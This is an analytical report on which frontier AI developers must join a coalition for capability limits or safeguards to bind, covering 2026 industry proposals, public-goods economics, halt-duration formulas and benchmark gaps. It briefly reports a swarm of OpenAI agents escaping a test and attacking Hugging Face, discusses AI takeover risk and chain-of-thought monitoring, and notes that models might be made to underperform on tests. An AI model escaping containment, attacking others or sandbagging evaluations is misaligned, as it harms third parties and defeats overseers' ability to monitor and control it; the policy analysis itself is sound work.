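# Which AI developers must join for collective restraint to bind

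## What developers are being asked to hold back

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. At the end of 2026, nearly everyone would count OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta, Microsoft and the AI unit of SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, are less clear cases. During the year, the heads of several of these companies began to say that AI progress should slow down, or that all developers should have to meet the same safety requirements before going further. They also said that no company could manage this alone. Collective restraint means that several developers hold back capabilities, or apply agreed safeguards, together.

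One view is that only two companies need to slow down. In September David Sacks, who chairs the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, told the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI that they had a duopoly on the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked, without an antitrust exemption or a regulator. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints his post with approval. But in July 1,224 employees of frontier developers had signed an open letter, reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which said that every company and every country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support work on the tools that a joint slowdown would need. 80,000 Hours, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), explains that each week one company waits,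 its rivals can release something better and take its customers, investors and researchers.

Sacks is right that nobody needs permission to slow down, but his argument also depends on the next company being far enough behind for the slowdown to matter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", in a passage that The Business Times quotes in *‘Beyond our control’*.

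### From pretraining to release

Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous quantity of text and code, from which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). In reinforcement learning, which comes next, they set the model tasks, score its attempts, and adjust it towards whatever scored well. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks most of a model's ability comes from pretraining and that the later techniques bring it out, according to *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* in The Free Press Journal. After training, the developer's own staff use the model, including on the code and experiments that go into its successor, before the company releases it to customers.

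A developer can hold back at any of these points, and Anthropic reports doing so at three. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, it delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, postponed the full internal deployment of another, and paused the general release of new frontier models. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for a time in the summer. None of these steps removes products that people already use.

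How much a restraint slows AI development depends on the stage at which it applies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count release delays as pacing, because a developer that withholds a finished model from the public for six months has not slowed the growth of its internal capabilities. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), raises a similar objection to limits on training. He argues that if developers agree not to train models above some level, their researchers will still find better training methods, and a rival that stole this growing stock of unused know-how could abruptly end the slowdown. He would rather cap the computing power used for research and training.

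In 2023, Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* that whenever one developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, all developers should stop training and deploying similar models, restrict access to those already in use, and publish no related research until they had adequate precautions in place. They described four versions of the scheme, ranging from voluntary pauses under public pressure to pauses required by law.

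The proposals of 2026 mix two kinds of restraint. Capability restraint means not training, using or releasing models above an agreed level, or advancing more slowly than one could. Safeguards are measures that stop a model of given capability from being misused or stolen, or from acting outside its instructions, such as refusing to help with a cyberattack or guarding the files that hold the trained model. A company can adopt either without the other. A capability limit fails if one developer exceeds it, while safeguards can fail because of a developer well behind the leaders, if its model is already capable enough to do damage and has no protections. Much of what companies now propose combines the two by letting a developer cross a capability threshold once its safeguards are good enough.

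### What it means for restraint to bind

"Binding" has two meanings here, and the usual one is that members keep their word. The evidence that they do is thin so far. *Same Song, New Ticker*, by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its training run or will see the day it begins, so the delay rests on the company's own account. The author still believes that something moved, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The same prospectus states that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

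In the other sense, restraint binds if it changes what the most capable AI system anywhere can do, or what the least protected dangerous one can do. The question of which developers must join is about this wider effect. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped at some level, let inspectors in and never cheated. If a third company passed that level four months later, the agreement would have held back the frontier for four months, even though it bound its members perfectly. Good faith among members is necessary for the wider effect, unless they would have stopped anyway, but it is far from sufficient.

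### Amodei's three steps

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei fears that a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels would greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend).

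His first step is embedded evaluators. Every frontier company would give an outside team, such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of access an employee has. The team could then check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. His precedent is bank supervisors who work inside the banks. Anthropic committed to this step unilaterally. The step makes promises checkable, but it is not capability restraint or, strictly, a safeguard. How much evaluators can check depends on their access, and thezvi judges in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that in practice the companies have given them less than an employee would get, partly to protect intellectual property.

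In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". The law firm Holland & Knight writes in *AI Pacing Agreements* that such limits could cover the computing power used for training, the nature of the training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. They could also be checkpoints, where a model that shows a certain hacking ability, for example, must pass specified alignment tests before work on it continues. Competitors who agree to limit output risk breaking antitrust law, so Amodei wants the government to mediate or grant a waiver.

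The third step brings in authoritarian governments, above all China's. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, lists four levels of ambition for this step, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. They include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei models on SALT, the US–Soviet agreements that capped missile numbers. The newspaper raises what seems a good objection, that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. TechRadar, in *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, reported that in September President Trump rejected a slowdown because it would let China catch up, and Beijing called the appeals fearmongering.

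Each step requires more participants, from individual frontier companies to all those in democracies and then to states. Amodei does not insist on taking the steps in order, and he does not rely on voluntary participation for the second. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he wrote that the most effective method is regulation of all US frontier companies, because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". In September he did not specify how much developers should slow down. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that no supporter had named a model that would be delayed, or said whether slowing down meant one more week of testing or six months between generations.

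### A wait before the next model

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) sets out five principles for US legislation. The first three would require developers to assess the risks of their models, have the models tested and audited, and host embedded evaluators. The fourth is a speed limit, meant to keep AI from taking over its own improvement completely, and the fifth is pacing. Under the speed limit, a developer that finished a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build later ones. Anthropic has meanwhile adopted a 14-day version for itself, which it may lengthen. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt.

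During the wait, the company can keep training and using its older models to help. It gives up only the help its newest model would have added. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI assistance as without it, but that figure covers AI assistance in general, and most of the speedup would presumably remain if only the newest model were barred from helping. The argument for the wait is that it prevents a very fast loop in which each model starts work on its successor the day it is finished.

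Here the necessary participants are all the frontier developers that Congress can regulate. A statute would bind them more firmly than a voluntary agreement. Amodei would also let public agencies or licensed outside testers block the training or deployment of a model, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. But a US statute on its own does not slow a developer in China. His proposal also leaves much to the judgment of whoever applies the rule, who must decide when a model is enough of an advance to trigger it and which research counts as safety work. Tech Trenches objects that under Anthropic's own 14-day rule, the company itself decides which research counts.

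### Pachocki's common limits

OpenAI's proposals start from a measurement. On 22 November Pachocki suggested that developers track and publish perplexity, which expresses how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Take a passage of N tokens and let pᵢ be the probability the model gave to the i-th token, just before seeing it. Then

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time. Lower is better.

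OpenAI measures log-perplexity on text held out from its internal codebase, according to *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026). GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models started to settle open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but says he does not know what they will be. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical (geometric mean) probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37% at 0.99 to 47% at 0.76, and would reach about 50% in the range that worries him. He thinks AI-driven research could bring many such small steps in quick succession as soon as 2027.

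The restraint would be a set of "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to go past the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. One proposed milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the current practice of reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

Pachocki himself listed the weaknesses of perplexity as a measure, and Mint reproduces the list in *What is perplexity metric*. Companies use different data, so comparison is hard. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about, and nobody knows how low it can go. The most serious weakness for a limit is that perplexity misses everything that happens after pretraining. thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's own chart, although they are almost three years apart.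 In those years OpenAI's models learned to reason at length, and a limit on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of that progress. A limit would therefore have to rely heavily on "other measurements".

Pachocki addresses frontier model developers in general. International Business Times, in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), takes this to mean at least Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit. Microsoft responded by publishing its own perplexity figure, a step towards transparency that does not commit it to any limit. PYMNTS notes in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that Pachocki set no first limit or date. He also did not say who would verify compliance. He forecasts that new abilities will appear in the 0.68 to 0.70 window, but he has not proposed that developers stop there.

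### Altman and Brockman on superintelligence

Eight days later, and a few hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman turned the idea into two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. One is that there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The other is that a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. They think the test at the first threshold should be whether people can still monitor the model.

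The limit relative to people is the more radical of these. Altman and Brockman apply it even to a perfectly aligned system, arguing that something vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. Good safeguards alone would therefore not justify continuing, though the limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The principle about thresholds is the familiar hybrid, and its rationale is partly commercial, since shared standards keep careful developers from losing ground to careless competitors. Altman and Brockman mention that OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September without knowing whether other companies kept to comparable standards.

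OpenAI's leaders want a commitment from "every frontier lab". Diario TI notes that they do not say where the first limit lies, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it, and that they give governments no specific role. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" in a post that NDTV Profit reprints in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI's leaders and Amodei differ mostly over who decides, since they describe an agreement among developers and he wants a law. They are closer on measurement, as Amodei welcomed the perplexity figures as a step towards a common yardstick.

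"Every frontier lab" is also hard to apply, because someone has to define where the frontier stops. Legislators have tended to use money as a proxy. Lawfare describes AI bills that apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Such a law would not cover a company that had several billion dollars of investment but nothing yet on sale, whatever it was training.

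## How to tell whether a coalition is large enough

A coalition is the group of developers that have accepted a restraint, and every other developer is an outsider. The coalition is large enough if no outsider can undo the restraint during the time its members want it to last. This can't be judged from a revenue threshold or a list of well-known companies, because it depends on what outsiders can do and how soon. Economists worked out part of this reasoning decades ago, using examples such as whaling and lighthouses.

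### Why one missing developer can undo a limit

A public good benefits everyone, including people who did nothing to provide it. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount available is the sum of what everyone contributes. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two other possibilities. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it gets as much as its largest contributor provides, which fits cases where one success is enough and anyone might achieve it.

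AI safety includes goods of both kinds. If one developer found a reliable alignment method and published it, all the others could copy it, so the search for such a method is close to a best-shot good. A limit on capability is a weakest-link good. If four developers hold back for two years and an equally capable fifth holds back for three months, the world gets three months of restraint.

Collective restraint is only as strong as the least restrained developer among those able to break the limit. A university laboratory that could not reach the limit within ten years will stay under it for that long whether or not it joins, so the coalition does not need to recruit it.

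Hirshleifer showed that the usual undersupply of public goods is milder under the weakest-link rule and worse under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, someone who does less than everyone else lowers the total for himself too, so he gains little by free riding. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people play such games in sequence, and the results strongly confirmed the theory. This is only mildly encouraging for AI. In the theory, a shirker just saves his contribution, but a developer that breaks a capability limit also gets the best product on the market, and that product is worth more the more faithfully its rivals keep to the limit.

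### The smallest group that gains by holding back

Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, studied either-or choices, such as whether to wear a helmet in ice hockey or join a "self-restraining coalition". He began with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. In his version for many people, k is the smallest number who can cooperate and end up better off than if nobody had, even though everyone else free-rides on them and does better still.

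One of his examples is a harbour that clogs when more than 40 vessels use it at once. There are 100 shipowners with one vessel each, and some of them agree to operate only a third of the time. If 90 owners join, they have 30 vessels out at any moment, the 10 free riders have 10, and the harbour stays clear. If there were 120 owners, all of them would have to join. The 20 extra owners raise the required membership by 30, and new AI developers could have a similar effect. In other cases, no group is large enough. If enough whalers hunt as they please, the rest gain nothing by restraining themselves.

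In the open letter that thezvi reproduced, employees of frontier developers in effect claimed that k is greater than one. If k equalled one for some actor, that actor would gain from acting alone and would face no dilemma. The economist Mancur Olson called such actors a "privileged group". *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) suggests that great powers might be in this position, for example if they enforced AI safety standards mainly for their own benefit. It adds that great powers acting separately could still set off more racing.

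Whether AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma is open to dispute. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) assumes in its headline that they do. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, thinks the incentives may favor restraint more than a prisoner's dilemma would. He imagines two countries, each of which puts the risk of human extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing looks sensible if the rival rushes, but if the rival waits, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, so a country that believes these numbers may well prefer to wait too. Schelling would have counted this among the cases where a better outcome enforces itself once everyone confidently expects it. But the players must believe in the risk, and Carlsmith concedes that some may not.

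In either case, k depends on the members' own payoffs with and without the restraint, whereas the aim concerns the most capable system anywhere. The number of members needed to achieve the aim can therefore differ from k. Two leading developers might both gain from a joint halt of four months, if they spent it repairing their security. Then k is two, but if the aim is to hold the frontier for a year and a third developer is four months behind, two members are too few. The number needed can also be smaller than k. A developer 18 months ahead of everyone could hold the frontier for a year by stopping, but might lose so many customers that it would never stop alone. Schelling similarly noticed that the number of cooperators that is best for the group as a whole can be smaller than k, in which case some people lose by cooperating unless the others compensate them.

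Schelling also assumed that everyone is in the same position, so only the number of members matters. The closest he came to including a large player was to count it as two people. Which AI developers join matters a great deal, so each one requires a separate calculation.

### A halt at a ceiling

Suppose the coalition agrees not to exceed a certain level of capability, the ceiling, and its most advanced member has just reached it. An outsider is g points below the ceiling on some scale of capability and improves by r points a year. Then

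time until the outsider reaches the ceiling = g / r

and

duration of the restraint = the smallest g / r among all outsiders.

The nearest outsider is the one with the smallest g/r, the time it needs to close its gap g at its yearly rate of gain r. In a hypothetical case where the gap is 5 points and the outsider gains 15 points a year, it closes the gap in 4 months, so the restraint lasts 4 months.

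If the members want a delay of D, they need every developer whose g/r is below D. Those developers form the minimum coalition, and if any one of them is missing, the limit fails early. A developer with a g/r of D or more can join, but it adds nothing to that delay.

The agreement starts to cause delay only when the leading member reaches the ceiling. If that member would have needed three more months to get there anyway, the gaps that count are the ones that will remain at the end of those months.

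When the ceiling is at the leaders' present level, g/r is the outsider's lag, the time it needs to reach what the leaders have today. People often estimate a lag by how long ago the leaders were where the outsider is now, but the two figures differ if the developers move at different speeds. Leaders who gained 15 points a year were 5 points lower 4 months ago, but an outsider that gains 10 points a year needs 6 months to make up the 5 points. A halt can also change the outsider's speed. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the American lead over China at 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies halted, since much of China's progress draws on American models and methods.

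The same formula works in units of computing power. Carlsmith uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every 8 months, as developers find better methods. An outsider with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need about 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years, to match a leader that has stopped. An outsider with a hundredth would need about four and a half years. These figures are uncertain because the estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months per halving. For the outsider with a tenth, the wait could be anywhere from about 17 months to nearly four years.

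### Slowing down instead of stopping

If the coalition continues at a reduced speed of s points a year, the outsider closes the gap by only r − s points a year, and

time until the outsider catches up = g / (r − s).

With the same gap of 5 points and the same outsider speed of 15 points a year, a coalition that moves at 7.5 points a year stays ahead for 5/(15 − 7.5) of a year, or 8 months. If the coalition moves at least as fast as the outsider, the outsider never catches up.

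The 8-month slowdown delays the frontier no more than the 4-month halt does. Suppose the leaders would otherwise have moved at 15 points a year, like the outsider. After the 4-month halt, the frontier is 5 points below where it would have been. After the 8-month slowdown, the coalition has gained 5 points instead of 10, so the frontier is again 5 points lower. Both set the frontier back by four months of normal progress, which was the size of the lead. Carlsmith calls this strategy "burning a lead" and says that it gains only as much time as the lead contains.

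The result changes if the outsider is slower than the leaders' normal speed. Suppose the outsider gains 10 points a year and the leaders' normal speed is still 15. A halt then lasts 6 months and delays the frontier by 6 months. A slowdown to 7.5 points a year lasts two years, in which the coalition gains 15 points. That gain would normally take one year, so the slowdown delays the frontier by a year. Against slower outsiders, a moderate slowdown can therefore delay the frontier more than a full stop.

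Under a halt, all of the time also passes at the capability ceiling, while a slowdown spreads it over higher levels of capability. AI Futures Project cares most about having time late in the process, when AI systems are automating AI research. It argues that going too fast is riskier then, and that more capable systems are more useful for alignment research. On that view, a coalition that halts early may use up its lead when the time is worth least.

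### Safeguards need a different list

A coalition for an agreement on safeguards has to include every developer above a danger threshold, the level above which an unprotected model could do serious harm. Distance from the ceiling is the wrong test here because a developer well behind the leaders can defeat the agreement. This is again a weakest-link good, but it depends on more developers because the threshold is usually below the frontier.

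Alaga and Schuett similarly base participation in their proposed coordinated pause on how dangerous a developer's models are. Lawfare calls their proposal the most developed of its kind.

An invented industry of five developers shows how the two lists differ. The ceiling is at 100 points and the danger threshold at 80.

| Developer | Level today | Points gained per year | Months to the ceiling | Above the danger threshold? |
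|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 100 | 15 | 0 | Yes |
| Birch | 98 | 12 | 2 | Yes |
| Cedar | 90 | 20 | 6 | Yes |
| Elm | 92 | 6 | 16 | Yes |
| Fir | 76 | 12 | 24 | In 4 months |

To hold the ceiling for a year, the coalition needs Ash, Birch and Cedar. With those three in, Elm is the nearest outsider and the ceiling holds for 16 months. If Birch stays out, the ceiling fails after two months even if the other four join. Elm has a better model than Cedar today, but Cedar is improving so much faster that it has to join and Elm does not. A coalition of the top three developers by current level would include Elm instead of Cedar and last six months.

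A coalition for safeguards must include Elm from the start, because its model is already dangerous, and Fir from the fourth month. It therefore needs four members at first and then all five, while a coalition for the ceiling needs only three. As long as the danger threshold is no higher than the ceiling, the list for safeguards will be at least as long as the list for the ceiling over the same period, because a developer must pass the threshold to reach the ceiling. A developer that halts stays on the safeguards list, because its existing models are still as dangerous and need protection.

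Both lists grow with time. When the year ends, Elm will be only four months from the ceiling, so the coalition could not renew the limit for a second year unless Elm joined. The list for safeguards grows faster because it includes every developer that crosses the threshold, even companies that may never get near the frontier.

A developer outside a safeguards agreement can also weaken the protections of those inside it. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that Anthropic allows itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer has already passed a capability threshold without them. This is reasonable for a single company, because strict protections on its own model achieve less when an equally capable unprotected model is available. But if every member had such a clause, a single outsider could give them all grounds to lower their safeguards.

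### What the formulas leave out

The formulas assume constant speeds for simplicity, but this assumption is probably wrong. Outsiders may slow down when they can no longer learn from the leaders, or speed up when AI begins to do their research. At 20 points a year, Cedar needs six months to close its 10-point gap. If its speed doubled after three months, it would cover the remaining 5 points in six weeks, and the restraint would fail after four and a half months.

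Outsiders' speeds are also uncertain, and with a weakest-link good the risk grows with the number of outsiders. Suppose five outsiders each have a 10% chance of reaching the ceiling within a year, independently of one another. The chance that none of them does is 0.9^5, or about 59%. With ten such outsiders, it falls to about 35%. So it is not safe to look only at the nearest outsider when many others each have a small chance of reaching the ceiling.

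Measuring capability on a single scale is another simplification. Carlsmith warns against it because AI systems can differ in generality and autonomy as well as skill. An outsider could be a year behind on a general index but level with the leaders at hacking. If the ceiling is meant to prevent cyberattacks, that outsider's gap is zero. The coalition could instead calculate g/r separately for each capability that worries it and use the smallest result. AI Futures Project suggests a unified measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, perhaps with a focus on risky abilities such as automating AI research. It also expects that companies might deliberately make their models underperform on such tests.

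The danger threshold is the hardest number to obtain for safeguards. If it is actually 75, not 80, Fir's model is already dangerous and the four-member coalition was too small from the start. Uncertainty about a threshold also makes agreement harder. Mengesha cites experiments modeled on climate negotiations, in which players had to contribute enough between them to avert a catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the threshold lay, even when they wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes.

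The most consequential assumption may be that the harm comes from the first system to cross the line. This makes sense if one uncontrolled superintelligence would be enough for a disaster, but less so if each developer that crosses adds a separate risk. AI Futures Project gives an example with three frontier companies, in which it converts a total risk of AI takeover of about 40% into a budget of roughly 1% a month for each company. If their failures were independent, three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month for 17 months would run a combined risk of about 40%. Two companies would run 29%, and one would run 16%. Under this assumption, every company that stops makes the world safer, even if its rivals continue, so restraint is useful in a coalition of any size. This is close to the old rule in which contributions add up. However, developers train their models in similar ways, so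 their failures are probably correlated. If all three had the same flaw, stopping one or two of them would help much less.

Other harms, such as job losses and many everyday kinds of misuse, depend on how widely people use the systems. For these harms, a member counts in proportion to its share of use, so a company with a mediocre model and a billion users matters more than a small laboratory at the frontier. A coalition whose members account for 80% of use covers 80% of the harm on the day it starts. If a quarter of its members' users then switch to outsiders with fewer restrictions, it covers 60%.

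## How far behind the nearest outsiders are

In mid-August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had the two best AI models that outsiders had been able to test, and the two were nearly equal. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, was about four and a half months behind, and Google was within a week of Moonshot. If those figures are right, a halt by US companies alone would have held the frontier for four or five months, whether two or five of them joined. But benchmark scores have known faults, and most of these developers have since released better models.

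### How the two main indices work

A single benchmark is a poor ruler for measuring gaps over several years, because the best models soon get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the scores from many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method gives each model one number for its general capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then

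expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch chooses the values of C, D and a that best fit all the scores it has. It can place a model from 2023 and one from 2026 on the same scale even if they share no benchmarks, because other models share benchmarks with each of them.

Epoch AI's index uses an arbitrary scale, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and a 10-point difference should represent the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of task that models could complete in METR's tests. Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point represents about 26 days of progress.

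The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, is simpler. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 as a weighted average of nine evaluations, with knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each counting for a quarter. The index is more up to date than the ECI but much worse for measuring lags, because the company keeps changing the tests. Version 5, from late October, was the largest rebuild since January, and its scores can't be compared with earlier ones. Alongside it, the company launched a separate Progress Index, modelled on Epoch's, for comparisons over time.

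### Scores in mid-August 2026

Epoch's table of 1 September covers models released up to mid-August. The fourth column converts the gap to months at a rate of 14 points a year, and the last column shows how much each developer's best score has risen since mid-August 2025.

| Developer | Best model and release date | ECI | Gap to the leader, in points (months) | Points gained in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
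| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, 9 June | 162.5 | 0 | 18.0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April | 161.7 | 0.8 (0.7) | 11.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3, 16 July | 157.3 | 5.2 (4.4) | 16.8 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 13 August | 157.1 | 5.4 (4.6) | 11.3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max, 2 August | 156.4 | 6.1 (5.2) | 11.7 |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Grok 4.6, 12 August | 156.2 | 6.3 (5.4) | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 13 August | 155.2 | 7.3 (6.3) | 13.2 |
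| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2, 5 August | 155.2 | 7.3 (6.3) | 22.1 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM-5.2, 16 June | 152.0 | 10.5 (9.0) | no earlier score |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5, 28 April | 142.5 | 20.0 (17.1) | 7.2 |
| Xiaomi | no model scored | – | – | – |

Small differences in this table mean very little. Epoch's 90% interval runs from 159 to 166 for Fable 5 and from 159 to 165 for GPT-5.5 Pro, so either could have been the better model. Moonshot, Google, Alibaba and xAI are within 1.2 points of one another. Google's entry comes from its cheaper Flash line, so it probably understates what the company could do at the time.

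The order can change a lot in a year. In August 2025 OpenAI led with 150, followed by xAI, Google and Alibaba. Anthropic was fifth, 5.6 points behind, slightly further back than Google and Moonshot were in August 2026. Ten months later Anthropic led. Meta gained 22 points in the year by replacing a weak line of models with a new one. Anyone listing the necessary members in 2025 based on the previous year's progress would have left Meta off.

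Amodei's claim that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" fits these scores reasonably well, though xAI and Meta were closer to five or six months behind. According to The Business Times, he was explaining why Anthropic's delay was a real sacrifice, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in such a race.

### What has changed since August

TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2, three Gemini 4 models, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max and GPT-6.2 Astra as November releases. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 took the lead on the Artificial Analysis index with 65, overtaking Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. But that score requires Fable's most expensive setting. At the next setting down, it ties with its main rivals at 62, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets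 Dumb*. Google seems to have recovered most or all of the ground it lost in August.

The Chinese developers look further behind on this index. When version 5 came out in October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and Moonshot's new Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 each scored 32, below the 36 of Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. These figures come from *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka gives 26 for Mistral Large 4 on the same version. Nobody can yet convert these gaps into months, because version 5 is too new to show how quickly developers' scores rise.

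Xiaomi, which Epoch's table leaves out, is probably close to the other Chinese developers. According to IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro ranked 26th in mid-October on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. That placed it between Alibaba's and Zhipu's best models.

### How often the lead changes hands

GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed 17 times up to summer 2026, and the median model led for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. OpenAI's o1 led the longest in that period, for just over three months.

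The seven-week figure is for individual models, but agreements are between companies, whose leads tend to last longer. In eight of the 17 changes, one OpenAI model replaced another. The lead passed from one company to another only nine times between February 2024 and June 2026, and only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google held it. Three times, OpenAI held the lead for six or seven months. Globaia, which uses later Epoch data, counts 12 changes between companies since GPT-4.

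The length of time a developer stays in the lead also doesn't measure how far behind its rivals are. OpenAI stayed ahead during those months partly because it kept releasing better models. If it had stopped, its rivals would have needed only to match its existing models to catch up.

### The lag of Chinese and open-weight developers

US companies built every model that led the ECI from 2023 to the end of 2025. Over that period, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was near the low end of that range, with a score that OpenAI had first passed 4.4 months earlier, in March.

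Most of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been, on average, four months and 8 ECI points behind the closed frontier. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the frontier takes almost seven months to gain 8 points. Epoch illustrates the gap with the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI more than eight months to cover. The gap in points matters more for a halt, and it suggests an average lag of about seven months in this period, though Kimi K3 later narrowed it.

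The UK government's AI Security Institute also thinks the gap is shrinking. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. These two models do less well on the ECI. GLM-5.2 appeared seven months after the first model to reach its score, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in its original April version, eight and a half months after.

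### What a halt would have bought

Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but a halt is still the easiest case to calculate. If outsiders advance at the leaders' original pace, a slowdown delays the frontier no more than a halt would.

Suppose a coalition had stopped in mid-August 2026 at the level of Claude Fable 5, and every outsider kept gaining 14 points a year.

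*Anthropic alone.* The nearest outsider is OpenAI.
162.48 − 161.71 = 0.77 points
0.77 / 14 = 0.055 years, or about 20 days

*Anthropic and OpenAI.* The nearest outsider is Moonshot.
162.48 − 157.33 = 5.15 points
5.15 / 14 = 0.368 years, or 4.4 months

*Those two and Google.* Google was slightly further behind than Moonshot, so its joining changes nothing, and the halt still lasts 4.4 months.

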